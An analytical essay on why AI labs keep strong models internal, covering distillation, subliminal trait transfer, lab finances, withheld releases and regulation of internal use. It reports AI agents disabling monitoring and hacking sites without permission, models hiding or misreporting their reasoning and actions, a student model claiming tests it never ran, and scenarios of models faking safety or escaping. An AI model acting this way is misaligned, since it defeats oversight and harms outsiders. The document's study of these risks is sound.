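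A month later, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contradicted at least part of this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, denying that any larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, interpreted this as a denial that Opus had supplied Sonnet's training data.

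Amodei's denial may not cover both of the models that Anthropic had sold under the same name. He said Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, or roughly January to April 2024, which fits the version released in June. SemiAnalysis was writing about the version released in October. But Amodei also described Sonnet as still ahead of its rivals, which suggests he meant the version then on sale. He was in a much better position to know than SemiAnalysis, so the claim about Opus should count as disputed, and as doubtful if he meant both versions.

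Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis could both be partly right about why Opus never appeared. Understanding AI suggests that Opus may have been too weak to justify its price but still good enough to improve a smaller model. A model that disappoints as a product can still help train others, which is one reason outsiders can't tell from the lack of a release whether a model failed.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta announced two models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which it called "a teacher model". Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, or weights, and used 288 billion of them for each token, compared with 17 billion for Maverick.

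Maverick learned from Behemoth during its initial training on general text. Its loss combined the teacher's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, in a balance that changed during training. Running Behemoth over so much text just to teach Maverick would have taken a great deal of computation. Meta reduced this by training the two models together, so that Behemoth's calculations for its own training also supplied the probabilities for most of Maverick's data. Meta ran Behemoth separately only on data that Maverick alone used.

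Meta credits distillation from Behemoth with substantial improvements in Maverick, though the announcement doesn't compare Maverick with a version trained without a teacher. Meta's stated reason for not yet releasing Behemoth was that it was still training, and the announcement doesn't say that Meta held it back to use as a teacher. Still, the case shows that a lab can use an unfinished model to improve one it releases to customers.

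### Reasoning models as a source of data

An argument posted on an online forum in January 2025 goes further than either case. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out a long chain of working before they answer. According to the argument, much of the point of such a model is to produce training data for its successor, and selling it is secondary.

The model tries a hard problem many times, going down dead ends, until one attempt reaches the right answer. The lab removes the dead ends and trains the next model on what remains, so that it can reach the answer more directly and then attempt harder problems. After repeating this process, the lab distils the result into a model cheap enough to sell. Outsiders might never see the models in between, because serving them would take chips away from training.

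A lab can get value from a success rate that would be useless to a customer. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt uses 20,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, one success costs $300. Few people would pay that for a single answer, but a lab might pay it for a training example that improves every later model.

The process works only for tasks where the lab can recognise the one success among the 999 failures. Participants in the same discussion asked where the training signal would come from for a task such as summarising a book, and nobody gave a convincing answer.

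The prediction about sales has held up less well. OpenAI sold o1-pro, the more expensive version of o1, and labs have kept selling reasoning models since. The o1-pro release was described as mildly surprising in the argument, which also included Claude 3.5 Opus as an existing example, shortly before Amodei's denial. The argument was probably right that these models are valuable as teachers, but it understated the importance of the revenue that pays for the chips.

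### What labs did in 2026

In 2026, several developers described a training practice that relies on models no customer uses. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*, an article on Hugging Face, surveys their technical reports. Training one model to be good at everything is difficult, because skills gained in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade in the next. DeepSeek therefore trained a separate expert model for each field when it built DeepSeek-V4. A single student model then generated its own responses, and the experts scored them token by token using reverse KL. Nvidia used more than ten specialised teacher models for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

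These teachers are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model (the model after its initial training on general text). They teach well because each has specialised. GLM-5's teacher was an earlier version of itself, which still had abilities that later training had weakened. Some developers still use the older method, in which a large model teaches smaller ones. Qwen3's developers report that this method took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. The survey covers nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI, so their methods may differ.

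Even when a lab has a much stronger model, that model may not be the best teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many pairs of teachers and students. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of failure to a growing gap between how a sophisticated teacher reasons and what a small student can imitate, and they adapt the teacher to the student first.

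*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) disputes how much the gap between teacher and student matters. Its experiments measure how well the student performed before distillation, which some earlier work did not do. The gap still caused problems in some settings, but when one teacher was much better than another, the better one usually produced the better student. The two results are compatible if the teachers in the first comparison were closer in ability than their sizes suggest.

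Practitioners also find it hard to predict which model will be the best teacher. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, natolambert writes that it is often "a smaller, surprising model", and that projects that publish their whole method have struggled to use the strongest models. He also thinks distillation contributes less to a model's final performance than it once did, because reinforcement learning now contributes more. If he is right, the need for a teacher is a weaker reason to keep the largest model inside the lab than it seemed in 2024.

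### Complaints that reach the student

When a lab sells the student and keeps the teacher, customers can complain only about the student. Suppose a customer finds that the student claims to have run tests it never ran. The student may be too small for the task, the lab may have rewarded confident answers, or the teacher may have written many such claims into the training data. The customer can't tell which of these is the cause, while the lab can at least search the data. But the quickest fix will often be to train the student further, which leaves the teacher unchanged.

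Filtering makes the complaints even less informative about the teacher. If 8 of every 100 teacher answers contain a false claim and the filter removes 6 of those 8, then 2 of the remaining 94 answers are bad, or about 2 percent. If the student makes false claims at that rate, its customers will complain about a fault that is four times as common in the teacher. This is good for the customers, but the lab may also use the teacher's unfiltered answers in its own research or to grade other models.

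The market still has some influence on the teacher. If a lab loses sales because its students keep acquiring a bad habit, it has a reason to look for the source, and correcting one teacher could improve several products. But customers influence the teacher only through traits that its students share and customers dislike. A lab that has used ten teachers must also work out which ones to correct.

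### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting the training data may not reveal where a student model got a trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else. They then train a copy of the original model on the numbers, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The copy names cats much more often than it did before training.

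Cloud and colleagues found this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in a small Qwen model. The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, when GPT-4.1 taught Qwen. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same parameters, then under certain conditions a small step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs, on any subject, also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The student that recognised 3s without having seen any had also learned more than its examples showed, but in that case the information was visible in the teacher's probabilities for "3".

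Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a training method that uses fewer computing resources because it adds a small adjustment to a model and leaves the original parameters fixed. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters, and it depended on the opening instructions. One student model named wolves in 9 percent of its replies before training. After training, it did so in 50 percent of replies when given the same instructions as in training, and in 13 percent when given none.

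Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning without LoRA in very small models. They also found that it can pass between models with different starting parameters, sizes and designs, though much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students came to favour the teacher's favoured animal more than any student in the control group did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, a different family, the figures were 14 percent and 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models.

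More serious traits than a fondness for cats can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, adjusted a teacher so that it always tried to cheat at a computer chess game, then trained students on number sequences it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. In another experiment, they trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's. All the students acquired their teacher's trait only partially, and the effect varied a great deal with the training method.

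These experiments deliberately used a teacher with one strong trait and a student trained on narrow data. They don't show that any lab has passed on a dangerous trait by accident, but they do bear on the choice of teacher. The effect has been weak or absent with a large teacher and a small student, the arrangement used for Behemoth and Maverick. It is strongest when the two share a base model, as some specialised teachers and their students do. Having the teacher grade the student's attempts doesn't avoid the effect. Tang and colleagues found that grading passed on preferences more consistently than training on numbers, and with less training.

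Filtering can't reliably stop such a trait from reaching the student, because each number in the list is unobjectionable. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced most of the effect to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Someone who already suspects a particular trait can look for those positions, but a lab that doesn't know what its teacher has learned doesn't know which traits to compare. The lab would have to test the teacher directly, which customers who use only the student cannot do.

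## Why labs withhold or release their strongest models

A lab can both sell a large model and use it to train smaller ones, if it has enough chips. But chips that are serving customers can't run the lab's own experiments at the same time. To get the most from its chips, a lab would shift them to the more valuable use until one more chip was worth the same in either. Revenue is a fair measure of the value of serving customers, but the value of research is harder to estimate because it comes later, in the form of better models.

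Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 in its prospectus, the document a firm must file before selling shares to the public, give some idea of how one lab makes this choice. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which partly relies on its own estimates, at most 27 percent of this spending served paying customers. At least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and the rest went to free access. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool for all these purposes and says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply.

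Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, so it took in about $6.80 for each dollar spent. Partner fees and marketing took about $1.30 of that, leaving $5.50. If Anthropic could have sold more at the same prices, each dollar of computing it kept for research cost it about $5.50 in lost sales. Presumably it expected the research to eventually be worth at least that much.

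The revenue Anthropic actually gave up was smaller if additional customers would have paid less than existing ones. Much of the research also went into models that Anthropic meant to sell, so $5.50 is not the value of internal use alone. Still, a lab can evidently give up a lot of revenue for research without withholding any model. If it reserves two-thirds of its chips for research, it can sell either its best model or its second-best on the remaining third, so it needs another reason to keep a particular model off the market.

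### How firm the revenue figures are

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the second quarter alone brought in $11.6 billion, more than twice the total for 2025, and that Anthropic made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion. These figures are fairly reliable because a company can face legal claims over false statements in a prospectus. The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge that arose mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable.

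*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. The figure comes from Bloomberg rather than the prospectus, so it is somewhat less certain.

OpenAI has postponed its own share sale until next year and has published nothing comparable. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. These figures are probably accurate, but they are nearly a year old, and one company in the industry grew its revenue 14-fold in that time. None of these totals shows how much customers pay specifically to have the newest model, which is the revenue a lab risks by withholding it.

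### What a lab gains by keeping a model

Stix and colleagues at Apollo warned in 2025 that labs might keep more of their AI for internal use instead of selling access to it. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most expensive employees. If a model could do their work, a lab with hundreds of researchers might have the equivalent of tens of millions, and Stix and colleagues think the revenue from selling access could soon seem small compared with the value of that work. One company, Safe Superintelligence, has already declared that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it will probably keep any earlier models in-house.

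In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business is using AI to improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Staff can keep using a model after it goes on sale, so its value for research isn't necessarily enough reason to withhold it. Stix and colleagues' argument also depends on what competitors would do with the model. They could use it to speed up their own research, or train a model on its outputs. Contracts forbid such training, but a seller may find it hard to tell who is doing it.

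A lab might release its strongest model but block only the uses it fears. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Anthropic has begun trying to stop customers from using its models for frontier AI research. If such a block worked well, a lab could earn money from customers without giving up its advantage.

Labs also have a less selfish reason for secrecy, which is that some customers misuse the models. In its filing, Anthropic describes how a hacking group backed by the Chinese state manipulated Claude Code in September 2025 and tried to break into about 30 targets, succeeding in a few cases. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic admits it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will correctly identify which capabilities to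 restrict.

Anthropic could also be sued for harm its models cause, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes. Withholding a model prevents claims arising from customers' use of it, but some legal exposure remains, because the models that broke into other companies' systems during tests harmed people who weren't customers.

Scarce chips are a fairly weak reason to keep a model completely secret, because a lab can charge more for a model that is expensive to run, limit how much each customer uses, or sell a cheaper version. In late September, OpenAI began selling GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as nearly as intelligent as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price. Sol was presumably good enough for most customers who couldn't afford Astra, and OpenAI kept selling Astra to those who wanted more.

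### What it gains by selling

The best reason to expect labs to keep selling their models is that they have promised to pay for chips they don't yet have. Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company can't cancel about 70 percent of that amount, or $441 billion. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

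Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. The company's revenue is about $67 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. It needs much higher sales or a great deal of money from investors, who will also want to see higher sales. But Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares to the public, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) considers it unlikely that a lack of finance will be the first thing to limit its growth. Anthropic could therefore probably afford to keep one model back for several months. Keeping its best models back for years would be much harder, unless customers were happy with the others.

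Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent between the second and third quarters, after more than doubling in the previous three months. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to the models, since users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though he mentions other possible causes, including the season. If he is right, a lab's revenue growth slows within months when the models it sells fall behind, even if it has stronger models it hasn't released.

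The length of a lab's lead also matters. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month more than the lab's current one until a competitor matched it. Competitors would need six months to match it on their own, or four months if they could buy the model and learn from it. A lab that released the model immediately would earn an extra $4 billion. If the lab waited three months, competitors would match the model three months after release, and the lab would earn only an extra $3 billion. Waiting makes sense only if three months of exclusive use are worth more than $1 billion to the lab's research.

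Now suppose competitors could copy the model within two months of buying it. The lab would earn $2 billion whether it released the model immediately or waited three months, so even a small benefit to its research would justify waiting. A lab therefore has the strongest commercial reason to keep a model to itself when competitors could copy it quickly once it is released but would take a long time to develop it themselves.

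By releasing a model, a lab also learns how it behaves in situations the lab's staff never encounter. Release probably helps with recruitment too, because researchers receive part of their pay in shares and often want people to use what they build. These benefits are hard to quantify, and they matter less for a model intended only for AI research, since its relevant users are the lab's own staff.

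### Four models that labs held back

Labs have withheld models for different reasons, and the official reason is rarely the only one that fits. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, citing its hacking abilities. The terms match that explanation, since partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. A company that only wanted to save chips could have sold the same capacity to the highest bidder. But the restriction also kept the model from competitors while Anthropic's staff continued to use it, so a competitive motive would have looked much the same from outside. Anthropic later sold a version of the next model, Fable 5, more widely, which suggests that it wanted the revenue once it considered the safeguards adequate.

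Labs don't control all of these delays. The AI Futures post attributes a delay in Fable's release to US export controls and says the government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A gap between internal use and release is therefore weak evidence of a lab's intentions unless we know who caused it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its strongest cyber functions. Fear of misuse explains this better than a wish for secrecy, because competitors could still pay to use the model's other abilities, including those useful for research. The restriction probably lost OpenAI relatively little revenue, since few customers need advanced hacking tools.

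OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. It had planned to release the model in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent than its predecessor at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. The company later said it was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its actions to users.

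These faults would have annoyed customers as well as endangering outsiders, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to fix them. It was also under unusual scrutiny, because it had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and technology executives were due at the White House the next day. This pressure may have made the decision easier, but it doesn't show that the stated reason was false. OpenAI released a replacement 50 days later, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to keep its most capable models to itself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November. OpenAI claimed that it outperformed Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

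In October, OpenAI published manuscripts with proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, produced with the help of an unreleased model. It got credit for the model's abilities without letting anyone else use it. An Anthropic mathematician similarly used a research version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and its mathematical library say they have verified the proof.

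*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) mentions both proofs but doesn't give OpenAI's reason for keeping its model private. The model may be unfinished, too expensive to serve or too hard to control, or OpenAI may want to use it for its own research first. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so they learn almost nothing from the published results about which of these is true.

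### How far ahead the labs are

The known intervals between internal use and release vary widely. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates human voices, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. They also cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. Mythos Preview reached its first partners six weeks after staff began using it, but the public still had no access after about four months.

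These examples don't show whether the gap is growing. People tend to hear about the long delays, and the dates don't always mark the same event, since staff may not use a finished model every day. The same delay can also matter more than it once did. If Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, a three-month lead contains roughly as much progress as a six-month lead did earlier.

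The latest evidence on the size of the gap is from November and is mostly hearsay. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the labs' unreleased models were far more powerful than the ones on sale, and that in tests some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some employees wanted the labs to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. With that many sources, the debate is probably real. But the sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is too vague to show how large the gap is.

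Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such a policy. Exame distinguishes the debate from actual decisions and notes that OpenAI released new models on 17 November and began offering another version in ChatGPT on 23 November. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model in order to improve security.

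### Would delaying release make the public safer?

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The AI Futures post argues that doing so can even make things worse.

The argument starts from a disaster much like Apollo's loss-of-control scenario, in which each model builds a more capable successor until the lab releases a system that can take over the world. Testing each model before release may not prevent this, even though the harm happens after release, because the system's goals depend on the earlier model that did the research. If that model had bad goals, or served only a few people inside the company, by the time of release it may be too late to stop its successor. A very capable successor might pass the tests by pretending to be safe, influence the people deciding whether to release it, or escape.

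Delaying public release therefore leaves the most dangerous step unchanged, while the lab's models move further ahead of those outsiders have used. Governments and the public have less time to react, outside safety researchers have weaker models to study, and a few people control the best ones. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the lab also slows development and internal use. For models that could nearly or fully automate AI research, it favors public release before labs use them for that research, so that faults appear first where the stakes are lower.

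This is a strong objection to treating release as the main safety checkpoint, but its strength depends on how much research the models do alone. METR found that the most important parts of model training at Anthropic still depend on people. As long as they do, people can correct a model's mistakes between one generation and the next, and the case for early release is weaker. Release also helps only if someone acts on what outsiders learn, and a lab could keep using a released model for research after hearing that it deceives people.

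The case for delaying release is clearest when a model gives attackers abilities they don't already have. Release gives those abilities to millions of people, and the safeguards have to stop any of them who try to misuse the model. The September 2025 hacking campaign involved a publicly available tool, and Anthropic concedes that people may get around its classifiers and monitoring. If a model helped a malicious group build a biological weapon, withdrawing access afterwards would not undo the damage.

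The AI Futures writer accepts much of this. Delaying release probably reduces misuse for weeks or months, and it may be more useful against biological weapons than against hacking, because biological attacks are harder to defend against. But labs can also train models to refuse questions about biological weapons without depriving many defenders of help. Over several years, the writer expects delay to do less good, since the public may have to cope with one large jump in capability instead of several small ones. The writer is more concerned that other developers would use a released model to speed up their own research, which would bring dangerous systems closer and shrink the leading lab's advantage. The writer still thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh these harms, but is far from certain.

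A reader of the post concluded instead that if internal use is the dangerous step, people should try to delay both internal use and development. The writer agrees that delaying release might help indirectly, by getting labs used to delay. Whether it would have this effect is a political question that can't be answered from the argument about goals.

Labs can also give access to selected outsiders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This works best for defending against hacking, because a company that finds a flaw in its own software can repair it before attackers get a similar model. It does little to inform the public, and the lab chooses who gets the advantage. The AI Futures Project thinks such limited access misses most of the benefits of full release. Labs could gain more of those benefits by including independent safety researchers and officials as well as companies with software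 to protect, though people with no prior interest in AI still couldn't see what the model can do.

### What would show that labs were keeping more

The share of computing that goes to customers is an imperfect way to assess Apollo's warning. Anthropic's share fell from as high as 44 percent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 percent a year later, but its spending on serving customers more than doubled over the same period, and its revenue rose much faster. A clearer sign would be for spending on customers to fall, or for sales to stagnate while customers were still asking for more, with the chips that became available going to research. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, outsiders should be able to track this in its financial reports.

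A widening gap between a lab's internal and released models would be more direct evidence that it withholds models for competitive reasons, if someone outside the lab could measure both. If released models lagged by three months, then six, then nine, with no new government restrictions and no unresolved safety problem, competition would be the most likely explanation.

Whether a lab's own staff use a withheld model can help show why the lab withheld it. A model that criminals might abuse can be reasonably safe with trusted employees, so heavy internal use of Mythos Preview is consistent with Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it. A model that exceeds its authority is dangerous anywhere, so that reason for keeping GPT-6.1 Astra from customers would have been much less convincing if OpenAI had expanded its use internally. OpenAI says it applies high standards to its own testing as well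 as to customers' use, and it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before it announced the delay.

Restrictions aimed at AI research would also be evidence of a lab's motives. A lab that blocks customers from using its model to build better AI may want to slow a dangerous race or stay ahead in it. If it were mainly worried about the race, it would probably limit its own use too.

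A lab could start selling what its best model produces instead of access to the model. Mills reports that some people see this as a solution, in which frontier models stay inside the labs and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Such a lab could have growing revenue, satisfied customers and regular product launches without ever letting outsiders use its strongest model.

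## What law and outside review can see of internal use

If labs keep their strongest models to themselves and sell only what those models produce, no customer will be able to report the models' faults. Regulators and outside auditors could do some of this instead. They can ask for session records, test results and interviews, which customers never get, and they don't have to wait for a fault to harm someone. But a customer learns about a model just by using it, while regulators and auditors can examine only what the law or the lab gives them access to.

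### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules for frontier AI, as they stood in January 2026, and found the same three gaps in each. It is often unclear whether a rule applies to a model that never leaves the company. Companies assess a model at fixed points, although a model in internal use can change every day. And regulators depend on a company to tell them which models it is running. Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to product safety law, which assumes that a firm develops a product before selling it and that the danger begins with the sale.

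A federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 shows the lack of information most clearly. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. A company could therefore break the law for years with a highly capable internal model, and outsiders would find out only if an employee reported it or the company released the model.

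### The EU's "own use"

The EU AI Act covers an AI system once a company sells it or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this wording covers a lab that runs its own system inside the EU, though nobody has yet tested that interpretation. The Act exempts research done before a system goes into service, and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a lab that uses a model to speed up work on its next commercial model can't rely on the second exemption, because that work is product development.

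The law is less clear about the general-purpose model inside the system, such as Claude, because the duties for such models begin when a company places one on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Connecting a model to tools and a company's codebase would probably qualify. But the same recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to providing a product or service to others. A lab could claim this exemption for its research agents. A regulator could answer that a lab whose models write most of its code needs them to provide its products.

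The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds detail for the most capable models. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must also update their assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has new tools. But the company decides which changes are material, so it could dismiss a long series of small ones.

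Regulators receive a detailed report on a model's capabilities only when a company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, they mostly get the company's general description of its safety procedures. If Kwon and Casper are right about Recital 97, companies arguably have to submit the detailed report for many internal models too, but Kwon and Casper don't resolve this question.

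### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review these assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so a lab could argue that a model is still an experiment even when hundreds of its researchers depend on it.

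The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The summary doesn't have to include the underlying test results, and nobody independently verifies it. A lab can also start using a model internally and announce it before the next summary is due. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement. If a 42-day period starts at a random point in a 91-day reporting cycle, the probability that a summary falls due during it is 42/91, or about 46 percent.

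The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must state whether internal use was involved. This requirement helps only if the developer notices the incident. Anthropic took until late July to find a break-in that one of its models had carried out in April.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who catches a model inventing results during ordinary work may not qualify. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and update them monthly on the investigation. Kwon and Casper add that, to report a problem, an insider has to recognise it, understand that it matters legally and accept a risk to their career despite the protection.

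New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It treats internal use almost identically and also leaves "extensively" undefined. It gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents, but it has no comparable protection for whistleblowers. Its main improvement is a register, which requires large developers to file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew the filing every two years. State officials will therefore know which companies to question, but not which models those companies are running.

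| Rules | What triggers a duty for internal use | Who receives the information | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Putting a system into service for "own use", a material change or a serious incident | European regulators | Regulators can request documents, but there is no routine independent check |
| California's SB 53 | "Extensive" internal use, the quarterly deadline or an incident | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody independent |
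| New York's RAISE Act | Registration, "extensive" internal use, the quarterly deadline or an incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody independent |

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does instead of what the company calls it. The duties could begin when the company relies on the system's work, connects it to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This would make it harder to avoid the rules by calling daily use research, but regulators would still need the company to describe that use honestly. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but harmless work can use a great deal of computing power.

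### A lawsuit after the break-in

California sued OpenAI over its models, but only after a victim had exposed the problem. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, filed the suit on 16 November over the company's failure to secure and monitor its tests. He alleged public nuisance and unfair competition, claims that long predate frontier AI regulation. He also said the hack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

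*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a twentieth of the lowest estimate of the computing cost of OpenAI's own investigation. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and those demands would probably worry the company more.

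The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure, in early October, that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also complains that the company's lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but prosecutors need a reason to sue, and much of the reason here came from Hugging Face's announcement and what OpenAI chose to publish.

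### What a useful report would contain

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single report that would meet requirements in the EU, California and New York. A developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. Under this proposal, Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview would have been due on 24 February, when staff got access, instead of in April. Model 2 would have needed a report even though Anthropic has no plans to release it.

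The guide distinguishes insider threats from other threats, and treats serious harm as requiring three risk factors at once. A developer can therefore make its case by showing that one of them is missing. The report would give specific indicators for each combination of threat and risk factor. It would normally cover only the company's most capable or riskiest internal model, to limit the work. Indicators about insiders would mostly go to regulators in confidence, since a public account of a lab's defences could help an insider evade them.

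The public accounts labs have given so far would not meet such a standard. For example, OpenAI's account of the long-running model it had suspended included no figures for incidents or for what the new safeguards missed. With those figures, a regulator could judge whether the safeguards worked and ask for an explanation if the figures got worse in the next report.

### What companies claimed in 2025

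In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published companies' answers to questions about their internal safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese lab, apparently claimed to have every safeguard listed, including live monitoring of suspicious outputs. xAI apparently had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, though it kept records of internal use for at least 30 days. OpenAI answered that it had no models at the "Critical" level, the highest in its safety framework, and that such models would need additional safeguards during development.

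In a later round, which it extended to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute also asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. OpenAI answered that the tests had finished afterwards, when its staff were already using the model.

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was doing considerably more than these answers suggested, including monitoring most of its staff's coding agents and restricting internal work on Astra. Anthropic had added its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. But OpenAI made many of its changes after the Hugging Face attack, so those are weak evidence that it would have strengthened its safeguards without an incident.

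The survey also shows how little an outsider can learn from a company's description of itself. One listed safeguard was filtering to prevent biological and cyber misuse. A company could truthfully report this safeguard and still have a gap like the one that left Anthropic's contractors using models without bioweapon filters. Someone would have to inspect the systems to find the gap.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

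Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, which was too late to catch the problems behind the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that such tests reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees.

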